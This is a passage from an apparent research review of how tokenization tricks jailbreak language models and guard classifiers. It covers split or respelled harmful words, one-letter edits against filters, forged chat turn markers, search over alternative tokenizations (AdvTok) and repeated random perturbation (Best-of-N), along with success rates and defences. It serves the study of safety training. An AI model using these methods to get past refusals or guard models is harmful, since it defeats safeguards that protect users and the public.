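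Li and colleagues make this case in the most detail. They tested each step of their causal chain on five open-weight models with four to eight billion parameters: two Qwen models and one each from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. For HarmBench requests that the models refused, they searched for character edits that would keep the text readable but split the safety-critical words, which mark a request as harmful.

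They first looked at the opening token of the reply, where a refusal usually begins. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) defines the refusal-affirmation gap at this position as the model's score for words such as "Sorry" minus its score for words such as "Certainly". When the gap closes, the model no longer favours a refusal. Splitting the safety-critical words changed the opening from refusal to affirmation on 80% to 100% of the refused requests.

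Only 48% of the flipped openings led to a harmful answer, with a range of 29% to 65% between models, so the attack succeeded on somewhere between 38% and 48% of requests overall. Li and colleagues used three automatic judges and put the uncertainty in their success rates at 18 percentage points either way. Given one harmful and one harmless outcome, they could also use the gap to identify the harmful one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure ranged from 66% to 98% between models, so the gap is a strong predictor of harmful answers for some models and a fairly weak one for others.

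When Li and colleagues mutated chosen words, they traced the disruption to the safety-critical ones, which rules out the possibility that any noise would have the same effect. They then used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from one run into another to find where its behaviour changes, and located the disrupted signal in roughly the last 30% of the layers. That is late for a problem that starts in the tokenizer, because if the fragments meant nothing to the model, the damage should already show in the early and middle layers, where models put split words back together.

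The remaining step in the argument is that the three public alignment datasets contain no fragmented prompts. Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples, and the scan would probably have caught any such prompts, since it detected at least 99% of prompts known to be fragmented about as heavily as in the attack. But the companies that made the five models keep most of their safety data private, so the scan is only indirect evidence of what those models were trained on.

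If the only problem were that safety training lacked examples of fragmented prompts, adding them should fix it. Li and colleagues trained 55 versions of the models to test this. They trained some with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. No setting of this method produced a fix that held up when the researchers changed the random seed or the pool of training prompts, at least on the three families where they could rule out the size of the pool as a confound. Other versions learned by imitating example replies to fragmented prompts. This stopped the attack on three of the five families, but it made those models more suspicious in general without making them better at recognising harm in fragmented words, so they also refused more harmless requests.

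### Respelled words in a mix of Hindi and English

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, studied the kind of spelling people use in text messages, such as "dezain" for "design". They wrote 460 harmful requests as hypothetical scenarios in English, then mixed in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, and finally respelled the sensitive words by sound. With no other jailbreak technique added, these shares of attempts drew harmful answers:

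| Model | English | Hindi mixed in | Hindi mixed in, sensitive words respelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 24% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% |

Respelling raised the success rate by 26 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 29 for Llama 3. At least 95% of their answers that weren't refusals were relevant to the original request, so both models clearly understood the text. On Gemma and Mistral, respelling lowered the success rate and the answers became much less relevant, so those two models probably misread some of the words.

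For Llama 3, mixing in Hindi did about as much damage as the respelling that followed. Changing the language can undo a refusal even when nothing is misspelled. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) showed this with ten models and 78 languages that have little training text. After translation, requests that the models handled safely in English drew unsafe answers 21.9% to 44.4% of the time on average, depending on the model.

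Aswal and Jaiswal estimated how much each input token contributed to a refusal by Llama 3. In English, "hate" and "speech" contributed strongly up to the 16th of the model's 32 layers. The rewriting changed "hate" to "haet", which the tokenizer splits into ha + et, and these fragments contributed little. They conclude that the tokenizer is the root of the vulnerability.

The measurement doesn't isolate tokenization from unfamiliar spelling, because "haet" differs from "hate" in both. The other main example is worse because it compares two languages. It replaces "discrimination" with "bhed bhav", which the tokenizer splits into five pieces but which is also Hindi for discrimination. The prompts for this analysis were also chosen from those on which respelling had made a large difference, so they can't show how common the pattern is. A better control would be a misspelling that is a single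 token, or the correct word split into several tokens.

Their second measurement is more informative. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations, to tell harmful from harmless English prompts, then applied them to the respelled prompts without retraining. Accuracy was at chance in the embedding layer, about 99% in layers 7 to 17, and back at chance from layer 24 onwards. Llama 3's middle layers therefore represented the respelled requests much like the English ones, but the resemblance disappeared later. This fits the late disruption that Li and colleagues found. However, the harmless prompts came from a separate general-purpose dataset, so the probes may have detected some difference between the datasets other than harmfulness.

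Aswal and Jaiswal then froze everything up to layer 17 and trained the later layers to treat each respelled prompt like its English version, without using any examples labelled as refusals. On 521 automatically respelled requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 46% to 22%. The tokenizer still produced the same fragments and the early layers still processed them the same way, so a good part of the weakness must have been in what the later layers had learned. The side effects are harder to judge because the relevance score leaves out refusals, so it can't be used to check whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests.

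Aswal and Jaiswal started from the hypothesis that pretraining includes informal spelling and safety training doesn't, even though their title emphasizes tokenizers. This hypothesis describes mismatched generalization without using the term.

### One letter that gets past a guard

The cleanest evidence for the tokenizer explanation comes from filters rather than chat models. In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) attacked nine text classifiers by adding one letter to the front of the words that most affected the verdict. Three classifiers looked for prompt injection (instructions smuggled into a model's input), three for spam and three for toxic language. Each group included one classifier that tokenized text with byte-pair encoding, one that used WordPiece and one that used Unigram. The researchers ran 1,000 samples through each classifier and counted how many of the samples it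 had correctly flagged got through after the edit.

| Task | Byte-pair encoding | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| Spam | 4% | 79% | 0% |
| Toxic language | 25% | 76% | 0% |

Tokenizers differ in how they split an unfamiliar word. WordPiece takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the rest. Byte-pair encoding applies its learned merges in a fixed order. Unigram picks the most probable way to split the whole word. If someone writes "hidiot" for "idiot", WordPiece and byte-pair encoding both produce hid + iot. Unigram produces h + idiot, which keeps the insult as a token, and the classifier still flags the sentence.

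The table alone doesn't prove that the tokenizer is responsible, because each tokenization method comes with its own family of models. All the byte-pair classifiers are RoBERTa models, and all the WordPiece ones are BERT or its smaller relative DistilBERT. Schulz and colleagues therefore tested the same classifiers with the text split differently. They split it with a Unigram tokenizer, then looked up the resulting pieces in each classifier's own vocabulary. Without any retraining, the average attack success rate on the six vulnerable classifiers fell from 33% to 13%. Nearly all of the improvement was on the WordPiece models, where the average fell from 56% to 18%, compared with a drop from 11% to 8% on the byte-pair models.

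A small limitation is that this method uses word-starting tokens where it can, although WordPiece has separate tokens for the same pieces inside a word. The classifier therefore receives what it would normally get for "h idiot", with a space, which isn't quite the same text. Still, the researchers didn't change the classifier's weights, and its classifications changed with the tokens it received, which is about as direct as evidence for the tokenizer explanation gets.

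Unigram's perfect record covers only one kind of edit, adding a letter to the front of a word. Schulz and colleagues mention another attack, Tokenization Confusion, that targets Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and other models with Unigram tokenizers. However, it often garbles a request so badly that the chat model behind the guard can't follow it.

These numbers also can't be assumed to hold for refusals. The classifiers are small models trained for one task, and a chat model may cope much better with a stray letter. Schulz and colleagues tried two of their altered prompts on a small Qwen chat model, and it responded to each much as it had to the original, including declining both times to reveal a password. The test was meant to show that the altered text stays readable, and two prompts are too few to support any conclusion about refusals in general.

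### Counting tokens

Other claims about the tokenizer have much less evidence behind them. *BitBypass* (Nakka and Saxena, 2025) replaced the sensitive word in each request with its binary code, with eight digits per letter and hyphens between the letters. The system prompt gave the model rules and decoding steps for handling it. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the plain requests succeeded at most 32% of the time, and the encoded requests succeeded between 48% and 78% of the time.

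The attack prompts had about 25 times as many tokens as the plain requests. Nakka and Saxena infer that the attack fragments the original words, which "possibly" tricked the models. But any longer prompt has more tokens, and most of the extra ones can't have come from the disguised word. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the average on one dataset rose from 21 tokens to 527. A ten-letter word takes up 89 characters in this code, so it accounts for at most 89 tokens. The other 400 or so must come from the rest of the prompt, which is mainly instructions.

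Nakka and Saxena's ablations suggest that the instructions accounted for much of the attack's success. Of the five modified versions they tested, two performed much worse, and they identify the system-prompt rules that restrict the model's behaviour as the key factor. This looks like competing objectives, as in CipherChat. Nakka and Saxena had no control for the token count that could show otherwise, such as a prompt of the same length that leaves the sensitive word whole.

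### Forged turn markers

By contrast, the tokenizer is unambiguously at fault when it lets an attacker forge the boundaries between speakers' turns. A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with reserved tokens marking where each turn begins and ends. For open-weight models, the strings that represent these tokens are public. If an attacker puts one of these strings in a message, or in a document that the model will read, the tokenizer may convert it into the real reserved token. The model then cannot distinguish the forged boundary from a genuine one.

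*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers and found that an attacker could forge reserved tokens in all of them. The setting developers usually recommend as a fix still left 56.6% vulnerable, mostly because it didn't cover the markers for tool calls and reasoning.

Yang and colleagues fixed the vulnerability without retraining any model, by changing only the tokenizer and the software around it. They removed the table that links the marker strings to the reserved tokens, and had the software insert genuine markers directly as token numbers. Of 16,415 variations on the marker strings, 27.3% produced a reserved token before the change and none did after it. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 89.1% to 88.9%.

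Even against forged turn markers, fixing the tokenizer stopped few attacks. An instruction placed after a forged user-turn marker succeeded 99.9% of the time before the fix and 92.8% afterward. A misspelled imitation of the marker, which never becomes a reserved token, worked 93.0% of the time, compared with about 62% for the same instruction with no marker. So most of the marker's effect came from its appearance. The models had learned to respond to text that looks like a turn boundary, and a tokenizer fix can't undo that. With forged system turns, the fix raised the attack's success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%.

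The reserved token mattered more when the system prompt told the model to treat the user's message as data. With that prompt, a plain planted instruction succeeded 4.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, while a forged turn succeeded 98.3% of the time. The fix cut the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%.

### Trigger and cause

The trigger of a failure is the change in the input that sets it off. For an engineer, the cause is whatever part of the system has to change to prevent the failure. When an attacker forges a reserved token, the trigger and the cause are both in the tokenizer. With a misspelled request, the trigger could be that the tokenizer splits words into fragments, while the cause is in the safety training.

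People who favour the coverage explanation can question whether the tokenizer even triggers the failure. A misspelling changes the bytes as well as the tokens, and unfamiliar letters can confuse a model that reads bytes instead of word pieces. The byte-reading model that Altıntaş and colleagues trained lost 6% of its accuracy on misspelled English, though the one with Llama 3.2's tokenizer lost 14%.

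Splitting words into fragments is also unlikely to explain these jailbreaks by itself, since tokenizers split many correctly spelled words too. A safety-trained model can presumably refuse a request about a poison even if the tokenizer always splits its name into four pieces. A misspelled dangerous word is different because safety training probably never paired those particular pieces with a refusal. Li and colleagues' own scan suggests this gap in coverage.

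Li and colleagues' repair experiments are harder to explain if the problem is a gap in safety training, since filling the gap either didn't work reliably or made the models refuse too much. The training may have been too light. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, and they limit their conclusion to that training setup. Aswal and Jaiswal's partial repair suggests that the training objective matters too. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, also made models more robust to adversarial token sequences by training them to behave consistently however the prompt is split into tokens, though benchmark accuracy fell somewhat. Both methods improved safety without a new tokenizer.

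The tokenizer determines how much a classifier must learn to catch TokenBreak's altered words, even if, as the coverage explanation suggests, training on words with stray letters might have been enough. A WordPiece classifier would have to learn that "hid" + "iot" is an insult, and then learn different fragments for other added letters, while a Unigram classifier already receives "idiot" as a token. The tokenizer therefore matters in practice when choosing a guard model, whichever explanation is right about chat models.

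Isolating the tokenizer's role in chat models requires changing how a request is split into tokens without changing its spelling. Geh and colleagues did this and got past refusals, but they too found fault with the safety training.

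## Same text, different tokens

Retokenization is a cleaner test of the tokenizer than misspelling because it changes the tokens but not the text. Jain, Day and Can (2026) point out in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* that typos, paraphrases and format changes all alter the text, so a model might be reacting to the wording.

GPT-4o's tokenizer has a single token for "doctor", but its vocabulary also contains "doct" and "or". An experimenter can therefore compare three inputs:

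| Input | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | doctor | doctor |
| Misspelled | doctro | doct + ro |
| Retokenized | doctor | doct + or |

The misspelled and retokenized words are split into tokens at the same point, but the retokenized word is still spelled correctly. If a model refuses a request in its usual tokens but answers it after retokenization, the spelling can't be the reason.

### Counting the ways to cut a text

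A word of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2^(*n*−1) ways to split the word. "Cat" has two gaps and so four possible tokenizations: cat, c + at, ca + t, and c + a + t. The true number can be lower because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. "I would like to see a doctor." has 29 characters, so it has at most 2^28, or about 268 million, tokenizations.

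Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 ways to tokenize "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary. Six letters can be split in only 32 ways, so the count presumably includes the space marker that Llama 2 puts before a word, which raises the limit to 64. The paper's abstract has more than 10^267 possible tokenizations.

A language model assigns a probability to each token sequence *t*. The probability of a text *x* is the sum over all the sequences that spell it:

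P(x) = Σ P(t), over every t that spells x

The probability of that text arriving in one particular set of tokens can then be split in two:

P(x, t) = P(x) · P(t | x)

P(x) is the probability of the text x, and P(t | x) is the share of that probability that belongs to one tokenization t. Wolf and colleagues use these two quantities to classify attacks. A misspelling such as "doctro" lowers P(x) because the string is rare, but P(t | x) usually stays high because the tokenizer still splits it in the canonical way. Retokenizing "doctor" makes P(t | x) tiny without changing P(x).

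Nobody can calculate the sum exactly for a long text. The 2024 paper proves that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Estimates from samples suggest that the canonical tokenization usually has nearly all the probability. One exception is "tongueless", where Google's Gemma model assigns 52% of the probability to tongue + less and only 47% to the canonical tokenization.

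### How models read unfamiliar tokens

Models can read text in non-canonical tokenizations, which is surprising because developers normally use only canonical tokenization in pretraining and safety training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with the prompts split into tokens in unusual ways. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the splits were random and 90.8% when every character was its own token. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

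Ordinary text gives a model some practice at connecting different tokens, because related words are often tokenized differently. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", and to predict text well, a model has to learn that the two words are related.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied the internal activations of three models given text split into single characters. They compared the activations at each layer with the vectors for whole tokens and could recover between 51% and 97% of the canonical tokens, depending on the model and the benchmark. Removing the recovered words from the early layers cut accuracy substantially, while removing them only from late layers had little effect. The models seem to rebuild the words first and then use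 them in later processing. Blocking information flow between characters of the same word in the early layers disrupted the rebuilding.

An attacker needs the model to produce a usable answer as well as read the text. Zheng and colleagues found that when they gave pretrained models a prompt split into single characters, the replies were close to gibberish, with words like "Yoou" and "haviin". After the first stage of instruction tuning, the replies were mostly fluent.

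The pretrained models could already recognize the words, though. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B repeated a retokenized word correctly 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Neither could reliably tell a retokenized word from a misspelled one. Given one of each, they identified the misspelling 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

Zheng and colleagues infer that both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a model treat odd tokens as misspellings. The pretrained model imitates the mistakes because it continues the text in the same style. The instruction-tuned model has learned that its reply is a separate turn, which doesn't have to match the user's spelling. To test this, they tuned a small Llama model with and without the formatting that separates the prompt from the reply. When tuned with the formatting, 79% of the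 words in the model's replies to retokenized prompts were common English words, compared with 7% when tuned without it.

Jain and colleagues show that the ability to understand retokenized text develops gradually. During pretraining, OLMo 2 7B's internal states for canonical and retokenized prompts moved closer together in all the layers they examined except the last. The model's success on programming problems with retokenized prompts rose slowly during pretraining and then sharply with instruction tuning.

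The ability also varies across languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that splitting text into tokens in unusual ways lowered Llama 3.1 8B's performance by an average of 23.7%, Qwen3 8B's by 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B's by 9.9%. The losses were greater in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces.

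### Searching for cuts that get past a refusal

Geh and colleagues asked whether retokenizing a request weakens a model's refusal more than its understanding. They first took one malicious request, tokenized it at random in many ways, and scored how far each reply complied. The canonical tokenization tended to get the lowest score, and tokenizations further from it tended to score higher. With Llama 3, the scores fell again at the greatest distances, probably because the model understood less of the request. Huang and colleagues got a similar curve with codes they made up on the spot.

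The AdvTok attack searches for a tokenization of the request instead of relying on chance, and it leaves the request's text unchanged. It starts from a random tokenization and tries small changes to where the text is split. At each step, it keeps the version that makes a chosen compliant opening to the model's response most likely.

They tested the attack on small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, using three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). They generated 32 replies to each request and used GPT-4o mini to score each reply for harm. The table shows the share that got the highest score.

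| Model | Tokens | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Canonical | 1.1% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3 | AdvTok | 23.7% | 39.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 | Canonical | 0.6% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 | AdvTok | 6.1% | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| OLMo 2 | Canonical | 0.3% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| OLMo 2 | AdvTok | 10.8% | 9.0% | 13.4% |

Retokenization increased harmful answers in all nine comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. On Llama 3, it beat all three text-based attacks used for comparison. On Gemma 2, it was weak, while AutoDAN, which surrounds the request with extra text, reached 49.3% on AdvBench. Retokenization can still strengthen another attack where it does little alone. On OLMo 2, retokenizing the request as well raised AutoDAN's success on AdvBench from 18.5% to 55.1%.

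The same token sequences also got past guard models. Llama Guard, which shares Llama 3's tokenizer, missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests in canonical form and 16.2% after retokenization. The search targeted only the chat model, so an attack designed for the guard might do better.

Geh and colleagues use the scale of training to explain why a model can understand a retokenized request but fail to refuse it. Pretraining is so large that the model learns to recognize a text's meaning across many of its tokenizations. Safety training is much smaller, so its effect extends only to tokenizations close to the canonical one. They argue that a full solution might require making safety part of pretraining.

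This differs slightly from the usual coverage explanation. Pretraining included Base64, and safety training presumably didn't. But neither stage normally includes the unusual token sequences that retokenization produces, so the model's ability to read them and its tendency to refuse both have to generalize, and the ability generalizes further.

### What happens to the refusal

Wolf and colleagues looked at why refusal fails, mainly in OLMo 2 7B. They began with the pretrained version of the model. In 20 ordinary sentences, they split one token at a time at each of 526 possible places and measured how much each split changed the probability of the following text. The median split had little effect, making that text about 10% less likely, and 39% of splits made it more likely. But splitting "river" into "riv" + "er", in a sentence about a river carving a canyon, made the following words about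 56 times less likely. Because a few splits matter far more than the rest, a search can find splits with unusually large effects.

They then attacked the instruction-tuned version with 200 AdvBench requests. With canonical tokens, the model gave no unsafe answers. When they split the text at random to add 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe answer. With AdvTok, 40.0% did.

These rates are probably too high. The judge was Llama Guard 3, and in a hand check of 56 replies it had flagged, only 39 were harmful answers to the request. The check used replies from an earlier run, but if the same share applied here, the 40.0% would be about 28%. The possible overcount matters less for the comparison between canonical and retokenized requests, because the judge flagged no replies to the canonical requests.

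To see what the attack did inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on its activations at the end of canonical prompts. The refusal probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The topic probe assigns a harmful prompt to one of six subjects, such as fraud or malware. They then applied both probes, without retraining, to other tokenizations of 63 harmful prompts not used in training.

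| Tokens | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random cuts, as many as in the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| AdvTok | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random cuts damaged both signals. The search damaged the refusal signal much more, and the probe classified 43 of the 63 attacked prompts as harmless. But the search damaged the topic signal no more than random cuts did. (Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time.) So damage to the topic signal doesn't by itself explain why the model complies.

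The search produces this selectivity because it keeps tokenizations that make a relevant, compliant answer likely, and the model can't give one unless it still understands the request. The researchers also ran the opposite search, choosing tokenizations to confuse the topic probe. This second search succeeded on 36 of the 49 prompts that the topic probe had classified correctly, while the refusal probe still classified 57 of all 63 prompts as harmful. The second search's results come from an earlier version of the experiment that had errors in the chat formatting, and the researchers haven't repeated it.

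A weak refusal signal might accompany the failure without causing it. To test this, Wolf and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They added this "refusal direction" back while the model answered the 80 attacked prompts that had drawn unsafe replies. The model refused 78.7% of them, and the rate of unsafe answers fell to 5.0%. When they added a random direction of the same size instead, the rate of unsafe answers was 92.5%.

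They conclude that the model's refusal mechanism remains intact, but attacked prompts don't activate it. The evidence is good, although the same direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts. The experiment therefore shows that the model can still refuse an attacked prompt, but not that it has recognised the harm again.

### Training a model to ignore the cuts

If refusal fails only because safety training didn't cover these token sequences, more training should fix it without a new tokenizer. Wolf and colleagues tried this with consistency training. They give a frozen copy of the original model a prompt in canonical tokens, and give the model being trained the same text split into tokens at random points. The model being trained learns to behave as the frozen copy did. This requires no harmfulness labels, because the frozen copy already refuses harmful requests in canonical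 form.

Only the prompt is retokenized, and there is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that a random rule *q* chose the cuts in the text the model had to predict. The model would then have to guess the cuts as well as the words, so that

average loss on the tokens ≥ average loss on the text + H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the rule, which measures how unpredictable the cuts are. Choosing evenly among the four tokenizations of "cat" would add log 4, or about 1.39, to the lowest loss the model could reach. With canonical tokens, H(q) is zero. Random cuts in the prompt also add nothing to the lowest loss, because the right answer doesn't depend on where the cuts fall.

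Training on retokenized replies also protected the model, but it changed how the model tokenized its own output. The attack succeeded 4.5% of the time against the most resistant version, and 42% of the tokens in that version's output were non-canonical. When the researchers retokenized only the prompts, fewer than 0.1% were.

The main training set mixed harmless instructions with 320 harmful requests, each of which the model saw about five times. For every prompt, the researchers sampled eight tokenizations with about 3.6 times as many tokens as usual. They then ran a new AdvTok search against each trained model. The last column of the table shows how often a model refused safe requests that look dangerous.

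| Training of OLMo 2 7B | AdvTok success | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Mixed prompts, canonical tokens | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Mixed prompts, random cuts | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Harmless prompts only, random cuts | 31.5% | 4.5% |

Training on mixed prompts with random cuts nearly stopped the attack without making the model noticeably more cautious. This required many cuts; with only 1.28 times the usual number of tokens, attack success was still 16.5%. After this training, the refusal probe, which the researchers never retrained, classified 92% of the attacked prompts as harmful, so the signal it was trained to detect had survived the attack.

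The result for training on harmless prompts is the most informative one for the dispute. That training removed about three quarters of the difference between the model's final-layer activations for retokenized and canonical versions of harmful prompts, even though it included no harmful prompts. Yet AdvTok still succeeded 31.5% of the time, and the refusal probe barely improved. Processing the different tokenizations properly was not enough to restore refusal, and the model also needed training to refuse harmful requests in the new form.

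Other abilities generalize more easily. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found that random tokenization reduced the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%, and that training on randomly tokenized text largely prevented such losses. Ghosh and Jyothi found that training on several tokenizations of English text also made models more robust in other languages, though neither result concerns refusal.

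The consistency method also worked on two smaller models, but with worse side effects. It cut AdvTok's success rate from 32.0% to 0.5% on Llama 3.2 3B and from 38.5% to 9.5% on Gemma 3 4B. OLMo 2 had lost three to five percentage points on three standard benchmarks, while both smaller models lost more than 20 on a test of following instructions. Llama 3.2 also refused 19% of the safe requests that looked dangerous, up from 6%.

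### From odd cuts to typos and suffixes

If models treat retokenized words as misspellings, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, then training on unusual tokenizations should also help against real misspellings. Wolf and colleagues randomly replaced eight characters in each harmful request and tokenized the result normally. This raised the original OLMo 2's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. After consistency training on mixed prompts, the rate was 0%, even though the training had included no altered spelling. The model still answered harmless instructions containing the same noise as often as before. Training on harmless prompts alone gave no protection, and 26.5% of answers were unsafe.

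This is the best available evidence that misspelled and retokenized requests get past refusal in a related way. It also suggests that the problem is easier to fix than Li and colleagues' results implied, since their fixes were unreliable or made models overcautious. They used LoRA, a lighter form of training, but that may not have been the obstacle. Wolf and colleagues also trained a LoRA version on retokenized prompts, and AdvTok succeeded against it 12.0% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a LoRA version trained on canonical tokens. The two groups used different models, attacks and training objectives, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

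Consistency training protected OLMo 2 less against typos chosen by a search than against random ones. Charmer, an attack that searches for the most effective character changes, succeeded on 50.0% of requests before the training and 41.6% after it.

Results were even less consistent for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker finds by search and adds to the end of a request. These suffixes change the text but leave the tokenization canonical. The table shows how often one such attack, BEAST, succeeded. In addition to the version that copies the original model's output, the table also includes one that copies the original model's internal activations at the end of the prompt.

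| Model | Untrained | Trained to match output | Trained to match activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |

Training a model to ignore how text is split into tokens is not a general defence against jailbreaks. Matching the output made two of the three models easier to attack. Matching the activations made all three harder to attack, but it lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics by 54 percentage points and Llama's score on MMLU by 29.

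### A failure with two causes

Retokenization attacks depend on the tokenizer because they require a text to have several valid token sequences, so they would not work on a model that reads only bytes. They also fit the definition of mismatched generalization, since the model understands unusual tokens but often fails to refuse harmful requests written in them. Wolf and colleagues call retokenization "an especially clean version of this phenomenon". Retokenization therefore exploits both the tokenizer and a gap in safety training.

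The experiments rule out the extreme form of each explanation. Safety training does not depend only on the written form of a request, because splitting the same text into different tokens changes the result. Consistency training also helps, so a new tokenizer is not the only remedy. An engineer could remove the weakness by changing either the tokenizer or the training, though training leaves a small part of it in place and has some side effects.

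Retokenization confirms one step in the argument from fragmentation, that broken tokens can undermine refusal even when every word is spelled correctly. But it is still an open question how much of the damage from an ordinary typo comes from broken tokens and how much from the wrong letters. The random cuts that produced unsafe answers 22.8% of the time added at least 21 tokens, while a single typo adds only one or two. The tests with random cuts and random typos also didn't match the number of added tokens, as Tsuji and colleagues did in their work on typos.

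Retokenization is seriously limited as a practical attack because the attacker has to control the token IDs, the numbers that the model receives. That is possible with open-weight models and with the few services that accept token IDs directly. AdvTok also needs the model's output probabilities, although cutting the text at random doesn't. A service can block the attack by accepting only text, or by converting incoming tokens back to text and tokenizing it again. Geh and colleagues note that the conversion can lose information when different tokens stand for the same string, as 8,381 pairs do in Gemma 2's vocabulary.

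Ordinary chat users have no such control. They send text, and the tokenizer splits it the same way every time, so they can produce unusual fragments only by changing the text.

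## Random perturbations across text, images and audio

Anyone can scramble the spelling of a request and keep trying until a model answers. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, automated this with up to 10,000 attempts per request and got every text model in their main test to answer at least half of the requests. Similar attacks also worked with pictures and recorded speech, which don't pass through a text tokenizer. This only partly supports the inference that the text attack would survive a switch to byte-level models.

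### The loop

Best-of-N repeats four steps for each harmful request:

1. Change the request at random, but lightly enough that a person could still understand it.
2. Send the changed version to the model.
3. Have an automatic judge decide whether the answer is harmful.
4. Stop if it is. Otherwise return to the original request and try again, up to N times.

Every attempt starts afresh, so the attacker learns nothing from a failure. Unlike AdvTok, the attack doesn't need the model's output probabilities.

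In text, Hughes and colleagues randomly shuffled letters inside words, switched capitals and occasionally replaced a character. "Please book a train to Tokyo" might become "pLaESe boOk a TrIan to TkOyo". For images, they drew the request as correctly spelled text and varied its font, size, colour and position over a background of coloured blocks. For audio, people read the requests aloud, and the researchers then varied the speed, pitch and volume and mixed in noise, music or other voices.

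The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Because a judge's rare mistakes add up over thousands of attempts, they also read every answer it flagged. An answer counted if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. The loop stops when the judge flags an answer, so if a person then rejects that answer, the request counts as unbroken even though a later attempt might have worked. The researchers think this is why success on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levels off at high N.

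After 10,000 text attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts were enough for 49% of the requests. The next table compares text, images and audio at 7,200 attempts each.

| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 72% |
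| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 67% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |

A dash means that the researchers didn't test that combination. The audio figure for GPT-4o comes from the Realtime API, which handles spoken conversation.

The attack at first succeeded on only 5% of requests against Cygnet, a heavily defended model from the security company Gray Swan. When Hughes and colleagues added a system prompt that got the model to answer in the same garbled spelling, the success rate rose to 67%. The requests were equally garbled in both tests, so odd input tokens can't explain the difference. Wei and colleagues had found something similar with Base64, where encoding the answer as well as the question made the attack far stronger.

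These models are all from 2024. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that random text changes jailbroke the newer GPT-4.1 mini on 93% of the same number of HarmBench requests within 1,000 attempts according to one automatic judge, and 89% according to another. The true figure could be much lower, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that automatic judges can greatly overstate Best-of-N's success.

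### How small chances add up

Successes add up over repeated attempts just as a judge's false alarms do. With a chance of *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A model that refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000 can therefore still offer little protection against someone who automates the attempts.

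Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate over all their requests followed a simple curve,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

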